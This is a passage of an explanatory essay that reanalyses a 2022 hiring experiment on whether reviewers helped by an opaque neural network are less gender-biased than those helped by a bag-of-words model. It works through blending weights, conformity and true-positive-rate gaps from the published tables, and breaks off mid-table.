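# Do less interpretable models make human reviewers less biased? Self-reflection, accuracy and bias in joint human-AI decisions

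## The claim and what would show it to be true

In human-AI decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. Doctors use it for diagnosis, lenders for credit risk, courts for bail and sentencing, and employers for hiring. Organisations keep a person in charge partly in the hope that the person will catch the model's errors, including discriminatory ones. Results have been mixed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that many experiments have found that people with a model's help do worse than the model alone.

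In a hiring experiment reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) found that people helped by a neural network chose less accurately, but with less gender bias, than people helped by a simpler and more readable model. This result is awkward for the usual view that making a model easier to follow reduces bias because people who can see why it marked a candidate down should be able to tell when the reason was bad. Peng and colleagues wondered whether opaque models reduce bias because they "force human decision-makers to self-reflect more", but they had not measured reflection.

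### One recruiter, eight candidates

Suppose a recruiter wants to interview surgeons. Her screen shows eight short biographies, four of surgeons and four of other physicians, with two women and two men in each group. She does not know which four are surgeons. A column beside the biographies shows the four people a model would select. She has to pick four herself, and she can copy the model's list, ignore it, or take only some of its names. Whatever she submits is a *hybrid decision*, meaning a decision by a person who has seen a model's recommendation and may accept or override it.

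The model might be *interpretable*, meaning that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. The standard example for text is a "bag of words" model, which gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a biography, and ranks people by the total. Anyone can list the words that pushed a candidate up or down. The model might instead be a *black box*, such as a neural network, which passes the text through layers of arithmetic that no one can readily trace. Interpretability is a matter of degree. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained both kinds of model on online biographies, and chose a fairly simple neural network because it would be easier to interpret than most.

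Two numbers describe how well the recruiter does. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly qualified candidates, here the surgeons, whom she selects. The *gender gap* is the difference between the rates for women and men:

gender gap = TPR for women − TPR for men

A gap of zero means that qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection, a criterion known in the fairness literature as equality of opportunity. A negative gap favours men.

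One reviewer can be less biased than another but also less accurate. Suppose two recruiters, Anna and Ben, each work through 100 such slates, so that each sees 200 female and 200 male surgeons. Anna selects 180 of the men and 150 of the women. Her TPR is 0.90 for men, 0.75 for women and 0.825 overall, with a gender gap of −0.15. Ben selects 110 of the men and 110 of the women. His gap is zero, but his TPR is 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 that coin flips would average. He also turns away 90 qualified women, while Anna turns away 50. Because a reviewer can have a small gap by doing equally badly with men and women, a fall in the gap means little unless we also know how the TPR changed.

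The gap still matters because it compounds existing imbalances. If women are 30% of surgeons and a recruiter with Anna's rates screens the whole profession, women will be about 26% of the surgeons she correctly identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that whenever the under-represented gender has the lower TPR, it makes up a smaller share of the people correctly identified than of the occupation.

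Other definitions of bias do not always agree with this one. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) counted an outcome as biased if it favoured one gender out of proportion to the slate. Their earlier hiring study, *What You See Is What You Get?*, used the same four-from-eight format but without a model. By their definition, a recruiter who picks two women and two men is unbiased. But if both men are surgeons and only one of the women is, her gender gap on that slate is −0.5.

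### Three meanings of "less interpretable"

Researchers on this subject change different things in their experiments and call them all interpretability. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers cannot manipulate interpretability directly and can only change something else, such as the number of inputs or what the screen displays, and watch what people do.

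An experiment can vary the kind of model, as the 2022 hiring experiment did by giving some participants recommendations from a bag-of-words model and others recommendations from a neural network. Everyone used the same interface and nobody learned which model they had, so participants could sense how interpretable the model was only from its recommendations. Changing the model also changes everything else about it, including which candidates it gets wrong. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison at a fashion company, where staff decide how much stock each shop gets. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the readable model was a weighted average of three weeks' sales, while the opaque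 one used sixteen weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays. Staff accepted the opaque model's advice more often, but they also knew that their peers had helped to build and test it, which may account for part of the difference.

A researcher can instead keep the model and withhold the *explanation*, the information about why the model made its recommendation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to guess the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were identical. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-input model about as closely as the opaque eight-input one. On an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced, people who could see the coefficients corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected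 information overload, and the difference almost disappeared when they added a note pointing out the odd layout.

What the explanation is about also matters. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided parole cases alone, with a model's advice, and with the same sort of advice plus a display of the model's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than unaided ones, and were marginally fairer than those made with unexplained advice. A display of a model's bias serves a different purpose from a list of the words behind a score, so withholding one does not test the effect of withholding the other.

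Finally, a researcher can keep the advice the same and change what the user believes about its origin. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) gave 509 people the same demand forecasts. People who were told only that an algorithm had made the forecasts moved 49.3% of the way from their own first guess towards the advice. Those who learned that it was a simple average moved 36.5%, and those who received an explanation of a neural network moved 55.6%. The simple-average group, which relied on the advice least, reported the best understanding of its algorithm. Because the neural-network group received a full account of the calculations, the study doesn't purely test the effect of believing that an algorithm is inscrutable. In the published version, Lehmann and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect to whether the method seemed too simple for the task,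 and report that seeming too complex made no significant difference.

These results don't match, and there is no reason to expect them to. A finding that people override a neural network more often than a bag-of-words model does not imply that hiding an explanation, or telling people "this is a black box", will make them override more.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The self-reflection hypothesis packs several steps into one sentence. Unpacked, it runs:

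1. The person cannot follow how the model reached its recommendation.
2. So they rely on it less.
3. So they examine the case, and their own judgement of it, more closely.
4. So they notice and correct their own bias.

Each step in this argument can fail. Someone who can't follow a model may defer to it, as the stock allocators did. If they do stop relying on it, they may fall back on a first impression, where stereotypes would probably have the most influence. And even someone who thinks more about a case may not think about bias. A recruiter can study eight biographies carefully without ever asking whether she reads the women's differently.

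The later steps might also hold without the first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that interventions designed to make people think analytically reduced overreliance on a model's advice more than explanations did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters with and without a model on a real recruitment platform and reports fairer candidate lists where people deliberated more. Neither result depends on the model being opaque, so if deliberation is what helps, opacity is at best an indirect way to encourage it.

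### What should follow if the chain holds

If the claim is true, people should conform less to opaque models. *Conformity* is the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's recommendations, but people and models can agree for reasons other than influence. In the recruiter's task, two random pickers would match on half the candidates. A person with a TPR of 0.60 and a model with a TPR of 0.85 would match on 57% if they worked separately and their errors were unrelated. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that the person ends up with the model's answer in cases where the two disagree. Measuring this requires knowing what the person would have chosen alone, which many experiments don't record.

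If the claim is true, people should put in more effort, or think more about bias, when a model is opaque. Effort is usually measured by time, which is a poor measure. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which students would drop out, first alone and then with a model's suggestion. Participants took about four times as long over a suggestion with a written explanation as over one without. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, but participants presumably spent the extra time reading rather than reflecting. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over twenty seconds, probably because hard cases take longer. Better evidence would be people's own accounts of what they considered, or a sign that they went back and revised a choice.

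Reviewers should show *selective overriding*, meaning that they reject wrong or biased recommendations more often than sound ones. Overall accuracy cannot show whether they do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with a model that was right 75% of the time. The share of correct decisions was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with the most informative one, but this was because people followed the model more. They accepted correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and caught wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Accuracy can likewise fall because people follow the model less. A person who follows this model ten percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong, loses 7.5 points of accuracy on its good advice and regains 2.5 on its bad advice. Reflection about bias should instead lead the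 recruiter to override the model most often where it has passed over a qualified woman or promoted an unqualified man (or the reverse, if the bias runs the other way).

Last, the final decisions should be less biased than a blend of human and model decisions would be. If unaided people have a gender gap of 0.10 and the model has one of 0.02, hybrid decisions halfway between them will have a gap of 0.06 even if no one reflects on their own judgment. The *weight on the model* is how far the hybrid result has moved from the unaided human result (0) to the model's own (1). The hybrid result hints at an effect beyond blending only if its gap is closer to zero than a blend at that weight would produce. Opposite biases complicate this comparison, since a human gap of 0.10 and a model gap of −0.10 cancel at the halfway point.

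Even if a team's bias differed from the average of the human's and the model's, that would be only weak evidence for the claim. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) sets out a formal model in which a person starts with beliefs about a candidate and uses the prediction to update them. Such a person need not average their own judgement with the prediction, so averaging is only a baseline. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), summarising earlier experiments, likewise notes that a team's bias is not simply the sum of its members' biases, and that it varies with the task and with how the model's suggestions are justified.

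### Rival explanations

A smaller gap with an opaque model has at least four other possible causes. The simplest is that reviewers rely on the model less, without any reflection. If the model is more biased than the reviewer, ignoring it is enough to reduce bias, and reviewers can ignore a model out of distrust or boredom.

The opaque model may also be *a less biased model*. Neural networks are not guaranteed to be less biased, but in any given experiment one model will have the smaller gap, and people who copy some of its choices will make somewhat less biased decisions as a result.

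A subtler possibility is that the models differ in how much their errors overlap with the recruiter's. Suppose two models have the same TPR and the same gender gap. One misses the same female surgeons the recruiter would have missed, so its list confirms her mistakes. The other misses female surgeons she recognises easily and recommends the ones she would have overlooked. She will do better with the second model, and her overrides will look selective, though she has thought no harder. Ruling this out requires collecting unaided human judgements on the same candidates and comparing the human and model errors case by case.

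A gender gap could also arise by chance. With 400 qualified women and 400 qualified men, and TPRs around 0.60, sampling error alone will often produce a gap of up to 0.07 in either direction, or a difference of up to nearly 0.10 between two teams' gaps. Testing several occupations and several models creates many opportunities for one gap to be statistically significant while another is not, but that pattern is weaker evidence that the gaps differ than a direct test of the difference between them.

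The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect when people work with the opaque model:

| Explanation | Conformity | Effort | Overriding | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Lower | More | Concentrated on wrong or biased advice | Nearer zero than the blend |
| Less reliance alone | Lower | No more | Spread evenly | On the blend, near the unaided person's |
| Less biased model | Any level | No more | Spread evenly | On the blend, pulled towards the model's |
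| Error overlap | Any level | No more | Can look selective | Can leave the blend in either direction |
| Chance | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | Difference fails to recur in new samples |

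## The hiring experiment that raised the question

Peng and colleagues published their hiring experiment in June 2022, using data they had collected in two batches between 23 August and 4 September 2019. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants lived in the United States, had approval ratings above 95% and earned $15 an hour. The researchers did not select them for hiring experience. The task was narrower than hiring, since participants had to work out which of eight people held a particular occupation.

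### The biographies and the slates

Peng and colleagues collected biographies using a method that De-Arteaga and colleagues had devised for *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name, the words "is a" and an occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, then removed that sentence so it wouldn't give away the answer. They used pronouns to identify the person's gender. This produced 397,907 biographies in 28 occupations. They trained both models on 65% of the biographies, kept 10% for validation, and drew the slates from the remaining 25%.

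They then chose three pairs of occupations that their models often confused: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher. Each pair gave two tasks, with each occupation as the target in one of them. Every slate held eight biographies, four from the target occupation and four from the other, with two women and two men in each group. There were 200 slates per task, or 1,200 slates and 9,600 biographies in total. These easily confused pairs are a good place to look for gender gaps, but they don't represent the other 22 occupations.

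The researchers masked names as well as they could but left the pronouns in. One biography in their sample screen begins "She has taught", and another still contains the first name Ebrahim. So participants could usually tell who was a woman, and they could hardly have shown a gender bias otherwise.

Participants had to select exactly four people, and this makes the true positive rate equal to plain accuracy. Suppose someone picks *k* of the four surgeons. Her other 4 − *k* picks must be physicians, which leaves *k* physicians correctly unselected. She has therefore classified 2*k* of the eight people correctly:

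accuracy = 2*k*/8 = *k*/4 = TPR

The gender gap is harder to interpret here than in the team's previous study. In 2019, Peng and colleagues wrote fictional profiles and assigned the names and pronouns at random, so any gender preference had to come from the reader. The 2022 experiment used real biographies, and women and men in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. If the female surgeons on a slate mention operations less often, even an unprejudiced reader will miss more of them. The unaided gender gap is a fair measure of unequal outcomes, but only part of it, or none, may be a bias that reflection could correct.

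### Two classifiers and a coin

The bag-of-words model records only which words appear in a biography, not their order, and converts the sum of their learned weights into a probability:

score = *b* + sum of the weights of the words present

probability of "surgeon" = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

Here *b* is a constant that the model also learns. For example, if "orthopaedic" had a weight of 1.2 and "paediatrics" one of −0.8 (invented numbers), a biography with both words would gain 0.4 from them. The full model has 28 such formulas, one per occupation. Training penalizes large weights to keep the model from relying too heavily on a few words.

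Such a model can pick up gender without anyone intending it. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, only 14.6% of surgeons were women, and their bag-of-words model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. When the researchers swapped the pronouns, the model correctly reclassified some men, most often from attorney to paralegal. It had in effect learned that attorneys are more often men. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but didn't close them, since other words also correlate with gender.

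A typical neural network puts at least one more stage between the words and the answer. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a non-linear function, and the output layer then combines the units:

*h* = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

probabilities = softmax(*W*₂*h* + *b*₂)

In these formulas, *x* is the biography in numerical form, the *W*s and *b*s are learned numbers, and softmax turns 28 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because of the function *f*, the effect of one word depends on which other words are present. "Paediatrics" might lower the surgeon score in one biography and raise it in another, so no single list of weights describes the model.

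It's unclear how far this describes the network in the experiment. Peng and colleagues call it a "single-layer fully-connected" deep neural network, and say it is more of a black box because it is non-linear and deeply nested. "Single-layer" and "deeply nested" are hard to reconcile, and the paper gives neither the inputs nor the number of hidden units. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also used a "single-layer neural network" on these biographies. Theirs went straight from words to softmax, with no hidden layer, and they liked it because they could inspect the individual weights. Alexey Romanov, the first author of *What's in a Name?*, helped Peng and colleagues train their models. If he reused his own design, the "black box" was a second weighted list of words, trained somewhat differently from the first. Peng and colleagues' mention of non-linearity suggests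 he didn't, but their description isn't detailed enough to be sure.

The third source of advice, "Random", chose four people at random. The two trained models ranked the eight people by their probability of belonging to the target occupation and recommended the top four.

Both classifiers are small and old by 2026 standards, but larger models still have the problem. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, read the same biographies under different first names. It recognised pastors more often when the name was masculine and dietitians more often when it was feminine. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 was 76.4% accurate for women and 69.2% accurate for men on a reduced version of the dataset. Neither result involves a human reviewer, so neither directly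 updates the 2019 experiment.

### What the participants saw

One group chose without recommendations. Three others saw a column of recommendations beside the biographies, which came from the random picker for one group, the neural network for another and the bag-of-words model for the third. All three groups read that an AI had made the recommendations and that they could disregard them. They saw no explanation, confidence score or description of the model. Nobody could take part in more than one condition.

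The researchers told participants to spend five to ten minutes on the task, with about a minute on each profile, and warned that work done too quickly would not be approved. This was sensible quality control, but it also set a minimum level of effort for everyone, which would have made a difference in effort between the groups harder to detect.

The reported number of tasks doesn't match the reported number of judgements. Peng and colleagues say they posted 1,600 tasks for the unaided group and 4,800 for the three aided groups. At eight biographies each, those 6,400 tasks would give 51,200 judgements. They report 38,400, which is what 1,200 slates in four conditions would yield (1,200 × 8 × 4). Perhaps 4,800 was the total for all four groups, and someone later divided it by three to get 1,600. The error probably doesn't affect the results, but it leaves some doubt about how many people judged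 each slate. If 38,400 is right, one person judged each slate in each condition.

### Accuracy rose more with the readable model

The true positive rates were as follows:

| Target occupation | Person alone | Neural network alone | Person + neural network | Bag of words alone | Person + bag of words | Person + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
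| Paralegal | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Physician | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Surgeon | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Professor | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Teacher | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

People were not good at this task on their own, and with physicians and teachers they did barely better than chance. Both trained models significantly improved their scores in every occupation, and the random picker did not significantly lower them. But the better model helped less. Averaged over the six occupations, the neural network alone scored 0.85 and the bag-of-words model 0.83, while people using them scored 0.66 and 0.72, respectively. On average, participants would have done much better by copying either model's list.

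### The gender gaps

A positive gap favours women. The dagger marks gaps that Peng and colleagues report as significant at the 1% level.

| Target occupation | Person alone | Neural network alone | Person + neural network | Bag of words alone | Person + bag of words | Person + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paralegal | 0.09† | 0.11† | 0.03 | 0.23† | 0.15† | 0.07 |
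| Physician | −0.02 | 0.09† | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.07† | −0.03 | −0.16† | −0.16† | −0.13† |
| Professor | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Teacher | 0.10† | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When people worked with the neural network, the gaps between women and men never exceeded 0.03 in either direction, and none was significant. With the bag-of-words model, people favoured women among paralegals and men among surgeons, as the model did. For surgeons, Peng and colleagues plotted the rates for women and men and drew a line from the unaided people to each model. People using the neural network fell on the less biased side of its line, while people using the bag-of-words model fell on the more biased side of that model's line. Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that the models changed people's bias by more than their accuracy alone would explain.

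The results for surgeons don't fit the pattern when the recommendations were random. People who received random recommendations had a gap of −0.13, twice that of unaided people and close to the −0.16 with the bag-of-words model. The random recommendations themselves had a gap of only −0.04. Random recommendations have no reasoning behind them to understand, so if opacity makes people examine themselves, this group should have done well. Peng and colleagues nonetheless write that random recommendations seemed to reduce bias much as the neural network's did. That fits the results for paralegals and teachers, but not surgeons.

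Their text also contradicts their table on the neural network. They write that it showed no significant bias in any occupation, but the table marks its gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons as significant. The table is probably right, since gaps that large are unlikely to arise by chance with 400 women and 400 men behind each figure. This matters because they credit "an unbiased DNN" (deep neural network) with removing people's bias towards female paralegals. Unaided people had a gap of 0.09 in favour of women and the network had one of 0.11, so an unbiased network can't explain why the gap was only 0.03 when they worked together.

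The bag-of-words model did not always make people more biased. Among teachers, the gap was 0.10 without help and 0.07 with the model. People using the bag-of-words model had two significant gaps, as did people with no model. People using the bag-of-words model differed most clearly from those using the network in the size of their gaps for paralegals and surgeons, where the bag-of-words model was itself far more biased than the network. A weighted average of the human and model gaps can estimate how much of this difference could have come from the models.

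### When the model was wrong

To find out why the teams differed, Peng and colleagues turned to conformity. They separated out the cases where the model had misjudged a biography, and counted how often participants made the same wrong call:

| Target occupation | Random | Neural network | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Paralegal | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Physician | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
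| Surgeon | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Teacher | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

People went along with the bag-of-words model's mistakes about three-quarters of the time, and with the neural network's mistakes about as often as with random ones.

The neural-network group also accepted less of the model's good advice, so this doesn't show better judgement on its own. The paper does not report conformity for correct recommendations, but one can calculate it from the team's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the figures above. On average, people accepted about 71% of the neural network's correct recommendations and 81% of the bag-of-words model's. Overall conformity was roughly 80% for bag of words, 69% for the neural network and 68% for random advice. People therefore followed the neural network about as often as random advice, even though it was right 85% of the time.

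The figures for wrong advice are based on fairly few cases. Each occupation had 1,600 biographies, and the neural network misjudged only about 180 of them in the surgeon task. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to spot animals in wildlife photographs, and avoided this problem by choosing 80 images, half of which the model had classified correctly. The hiring slates kept the models' natural error rates, which is closer to real use but gives a less precise estimate of how people handle the models' mistakes.

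### What Peng and colleagues claimed

The researchers firmly claim only that a more accurate model reliably made people more accurate, that its effect on gender bias varied by model, and that people conformed more to the bag-of-words model even though the interface never changed. They advise organisations to test the human and the model together before deployment.

Peng and colleagues are more tentative about the reason. They suggest as a "possible explanation" that people came to trust the bag-of-words model because it ties its recommendations to particular words, which let people form an idea of how it worked. They cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in support, but participants in that study did not follow a clear, simple model significantly more than an opaque, complex one. Peng and colleagues raise self-reflection only in the discussion, where they ask whether the neural network and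 the random picker reduced bias by making people reflect and, if so, whether designers should aim for that effect.

Their own answer is closer to no. They call the use of a less interpretable model "a shortcut to true bias mitigation", but they don't recommend making hiring models opaque. They point out that the opaque model reduced accuracy, and they call for more explicit and efficient ways to get the same benefit, such as requiring people to reflect and justify their decisions where there is a risk of bias.

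The task instructions mention a brief survey, which could have asked about reflection, but the paper contains no survey results. In their 2019 study, the team asked participants to describe which factors mattered in their decisions. Asking this again might have shown whether people using the neural network thought more about gender, or thought about their own judgement at all.

### How could anyone tell that the model was opaque?

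The identical interface strengthened the design by ruling out differences in presentation, but it creates a difficulty for the self-reflection hypothesis. The hypothesis begins with a person who can't follow the model's reasoning, and these participants saw no reasoning, only a column with four people marked and four unmarked.

Participants may not have seen many such columns either. Peng and colleagues write that they showed each participant "a unique slate", which suggests one slate per person. Someone who sees only eight recommendations has little chance to learn what a model tends to recommend. And on any slate where the two models chose the same four people, participants in both groups saw exactly the same screen. Any difference in the groups' behavior must therefore come from the slates where the lists differed, and there the only difference was who the models recommended.

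Interpretability could still have mattered in one way. A bag-of-words model favours biographies with telltale words such as "surgical" or "courtroom", so a participant who skims for those words will find its picks sensible, including some of the wrong ones. A neural network with more complicated rules might recommend people for reasons that don't show on a quick read. Peng and colleagues had roughly this in mind, and it would explain why people accepted the bag-of-words model's mistakes so readily.

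It is a weaker idea than opacity, though. A participant who sees a puzzling recommendation may conclude that the AI is bad at the job, and then has no particular reason to doubt themselves. Participants treated the neural network and the coin similarly, which fits that reading well.

### Did people share one model's mistakes?

The high conformity to the bag-of-words model's errors might mean only that people would have made those errors anyway.

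Peng and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the models' picks with those of the unaided group. Each model's picks matched the unaided group's about 56% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the models. They concluded that neither model was closer to human judgement.

The check is too coarse for that. It lumps together agreement on correct calls and agreement on mistakes, and because each model was right about five times in six, the correct calls dominate. The mistakes can be separated out with a little algebra. Let *h* be the TPR of the unaided people, *m* that of the model and *o* the overlap between them. If both are wrong on a share *s* of the biographies, both are right on *h* + *m* − 1 + *s*. The overlap is the sum of the two, so

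*s* = (1 − *h* − *m* + *o*) / 2

and dividing *s* by 1 − *m* gives the share of the model's errors that unaided people also made. For physicians the overlaps of 0.510 and 0.526 look almost the same, but they correspond to about 47% of the neural network's errors and 52% of the bag-of-words model's.

Over all six occupations, however, unaided people shared about 45% of the neural network's errors and 46% of the bag-of-words model's. For surgeons, where people accepted the bag-of-words model's mistakes most often, unaided people shared fewer of that model's errors (about 40%) than of the neural network's (about 45%). These are estimates from rounded figures, but they count against the simplest version of the explanation, that people were just making mistakes they would have made without the model.

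The averages don't rule out subtler versions of this explanation. A gender gap depends on whose biographies people get wrong, and the published overlap isn't broken down by gender. One model might share people's mistakes about female surgeons and the other their mistakes about male surgeons, with the same total overlap. The models' errors may also have differed in how believable they were. If half of all readers would mistake a certain physician for a surgeon, a recommendation can easily persuade the rest. If one model's errors were mostly close calls like this, while the other's were a mixture of errors everyone would make and errors no one would, people would accept more of the first model's errors even though the average overlap was the same.

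The data for a better check are public in Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2024), which contains the 38,400 judgements. Because every group worked on the same slates, an analyst can compare, for each biography, the unaided participants' choices, each model's recommendation and the decisions of participants who used each model. She could then count shared errors separately for women and men, and check whether people still accepted the bag-of-words model's call more often on biographies that both models misjudged in the same way. If they did, the difference would have to come from the rest of the slate or from chance, not from that particular mistake. If the difference disappeared, the choice of candidates would be the likelier cause.

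It is harder to tell how tempting each error was, because one unaided judgement per biography isn't enough to distinguish a close call from a mistake most people would make. Measuring this would require showing the same 1,200 slates to several more people without any model.

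## Why the black-box team was less biased and less accurate

People who worked with the neural network chose less accurately mainly because they followed its advice less often. Their smaller gender gaps are harder to explain. Part of the difference comes from the models' own biases, and the rest could come from which recommendations people chose to override, or from chance.

Peng and colleagues did not estimate how much weight people put on each model. The weights, predicted gaps and tests that follow are calculated from their published tables. Those tables round most rates to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

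### Blending a person with a model

Suppose a recruiter copies the model's whole list on a share *w* of her slates and ignores the model on the others. Over many slates her true positive rate will be

hybrid TPR = (1 − *w*) × human TPR + *w* × model TPR

The formula also holds if she decides biography by biography, provided that she adopts the model's call equally often whether it is right or wrong. Solving for the weight gives

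*w* = (hybrid TPR − human TPR) / (model TPR − human TPR)

On the surgeon slates, people scored 0.61 alone and 0.68 with the neural network, which scored 0.89 by itself. Using the network closed 0.07 of the 0.28 gap between their score and the network's, a weight of 0.25. Using the bag-of-words model closed 0.13 of a 0.21 gap, a weight of 0.62. Averaged over the six tasks, the weight was about 0.30 for the neural network and 0.56 for the bag-of-words model.

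These weights are lower than the conformity figures of 69% and 80% because people who never saw a model still matched its picks about 56% of the time.

People alone had an average accuracy of 0.58. With the network's help they averaged 0.66, while the bag-of-words team averaged 0.72. If people had given the network the same weight as the bag-of-words model, they would have averaged about 0.73. Their reluctance to use the network's advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about seven percentage points, far more than the roughly one point its better advice would have added.

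### Good and bad advice moved people equally

Giving a model little weight need not hurt accuracy if the recommendations people reject are wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. She is always right if she overrides only its mistakes, but right only a third of the time if she overrides only its correct advice. By the same reasoning, people who matched the network on 69% of biographies could have had an accuracy anywhere from 0.54 to 0.84, depending on which recommendations they overrode.

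The published tables allow an estimate of how well people chose when to follow the network. Out of every 100 biographies, unaided people and the network disagreed on about 44. The network was right on 36 of these and the people on 8. Seeing the network's advice raised people's agreement with it by 13 biographies and their number of correct answers by 8. Each switch to the network's call adds one agreement, but it adds a correct answer only if the network is right and removes one otherwise. So people must have made about 10.7 good switches and 2.4 bad ones. They adopted about 30% of the network's calls both where it was right and they would have been wrong (10.7 of 36) and where it was wrong and they would have been right (2.4 of 8).

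The same calculation for the bag-of-words model gives about 55% in both cases. These percentages estimate reliance as Guo and colleagues define it.

So people followed the two models to different degrees, but they told good advice from bad about equally well with both. This counts against the self-reflection hypothesis, which predicts that people override the opaque model selectively. But the estimate compares different groups of people, and it relies on only about 130 biographies per task where the network was wrong and an unaided person was right. It also can't show whether people were selective by gender, because Peng and colleagues did not publish the agreement figures separately for women and men.

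In other experiments, reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products and sometimes had information the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight when averaging it with theirs, whether or not their extra information was valuable, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. People may therefore need to know what information a model lacks more than they need to follow its calculations.

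The weight measures how far people moved towards the model, but not why. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that blending formulas take the weight as given. In their model, a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows, even when both rest on the same evidence. If a recruiter and a model both respond to the word "surgical", the recruiter counts that word twice. When the shared evidence is substantial and the AI is weak, double-counting can leave her worse off than if she had seen no advice. It did not do that much harm in the hiring experiment, since both trained models raised people's accuracy on every task.

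### The surgeon slates in full

The same formula applies to the gender gap if people give the model equal weight for women and men. In that case the TPR for each gender is a blend with the same *w*, and subtracting one from the other gives

hybrid gap = (1 − *w*) × human gap + *w* × model gap

For surgeons, the unaided gap was −0.06, the neural network's was −0.07 and the bag-of-words model's was −0.16. The predicted gaps are:

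with the neural network: 0.75 × (−0.06) + 0.25 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.06

with the bag-of-words model: 0.38 × (−0.06) + 0.62 × (−0.16) ≈ −0.12

Blending predicts that the bag-of-words team will be about twice as biased as the neural-network team. The observed gaps were −0.16 for the bag-of-words team and −0.03 for the neural-network team. People using the bag-of-words model were somewhat more biased than predicted, and people using the network were somewhat less biased. Peng and colleagues saw both differences in their plot of the surgeon results.

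The gap also hides who gained. Each slate had as many female surgeons as male ones, so the rate for each gender lies half a gap away from the overall TPR:

| Surgeon slates (calculated) | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Person + neural network | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Person + bag of words | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Female surgeons did about equally well with either model. Almost all of the bag-of-words team's extra accuracy benefited male surgeons. An employer who wanted the two sexes to have equal chances would prefer the neural-network team, although that team would pick hardly any more of the qualified women.

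The results differed for the paralegal slates. The bag-of-words team selected about 78% of the qualified women and 63% of the qualified men. The neural-network team selected about 70% and 67%, so qualified men did slightly worse with the more readable bag-of-words model.

### Gaps that no even blend can produce

The calculated weights and gaps for all six tasks are:

| Target occupation | Weight on neural network | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Weight on bag of words | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
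|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.56 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Paralegal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Physician | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
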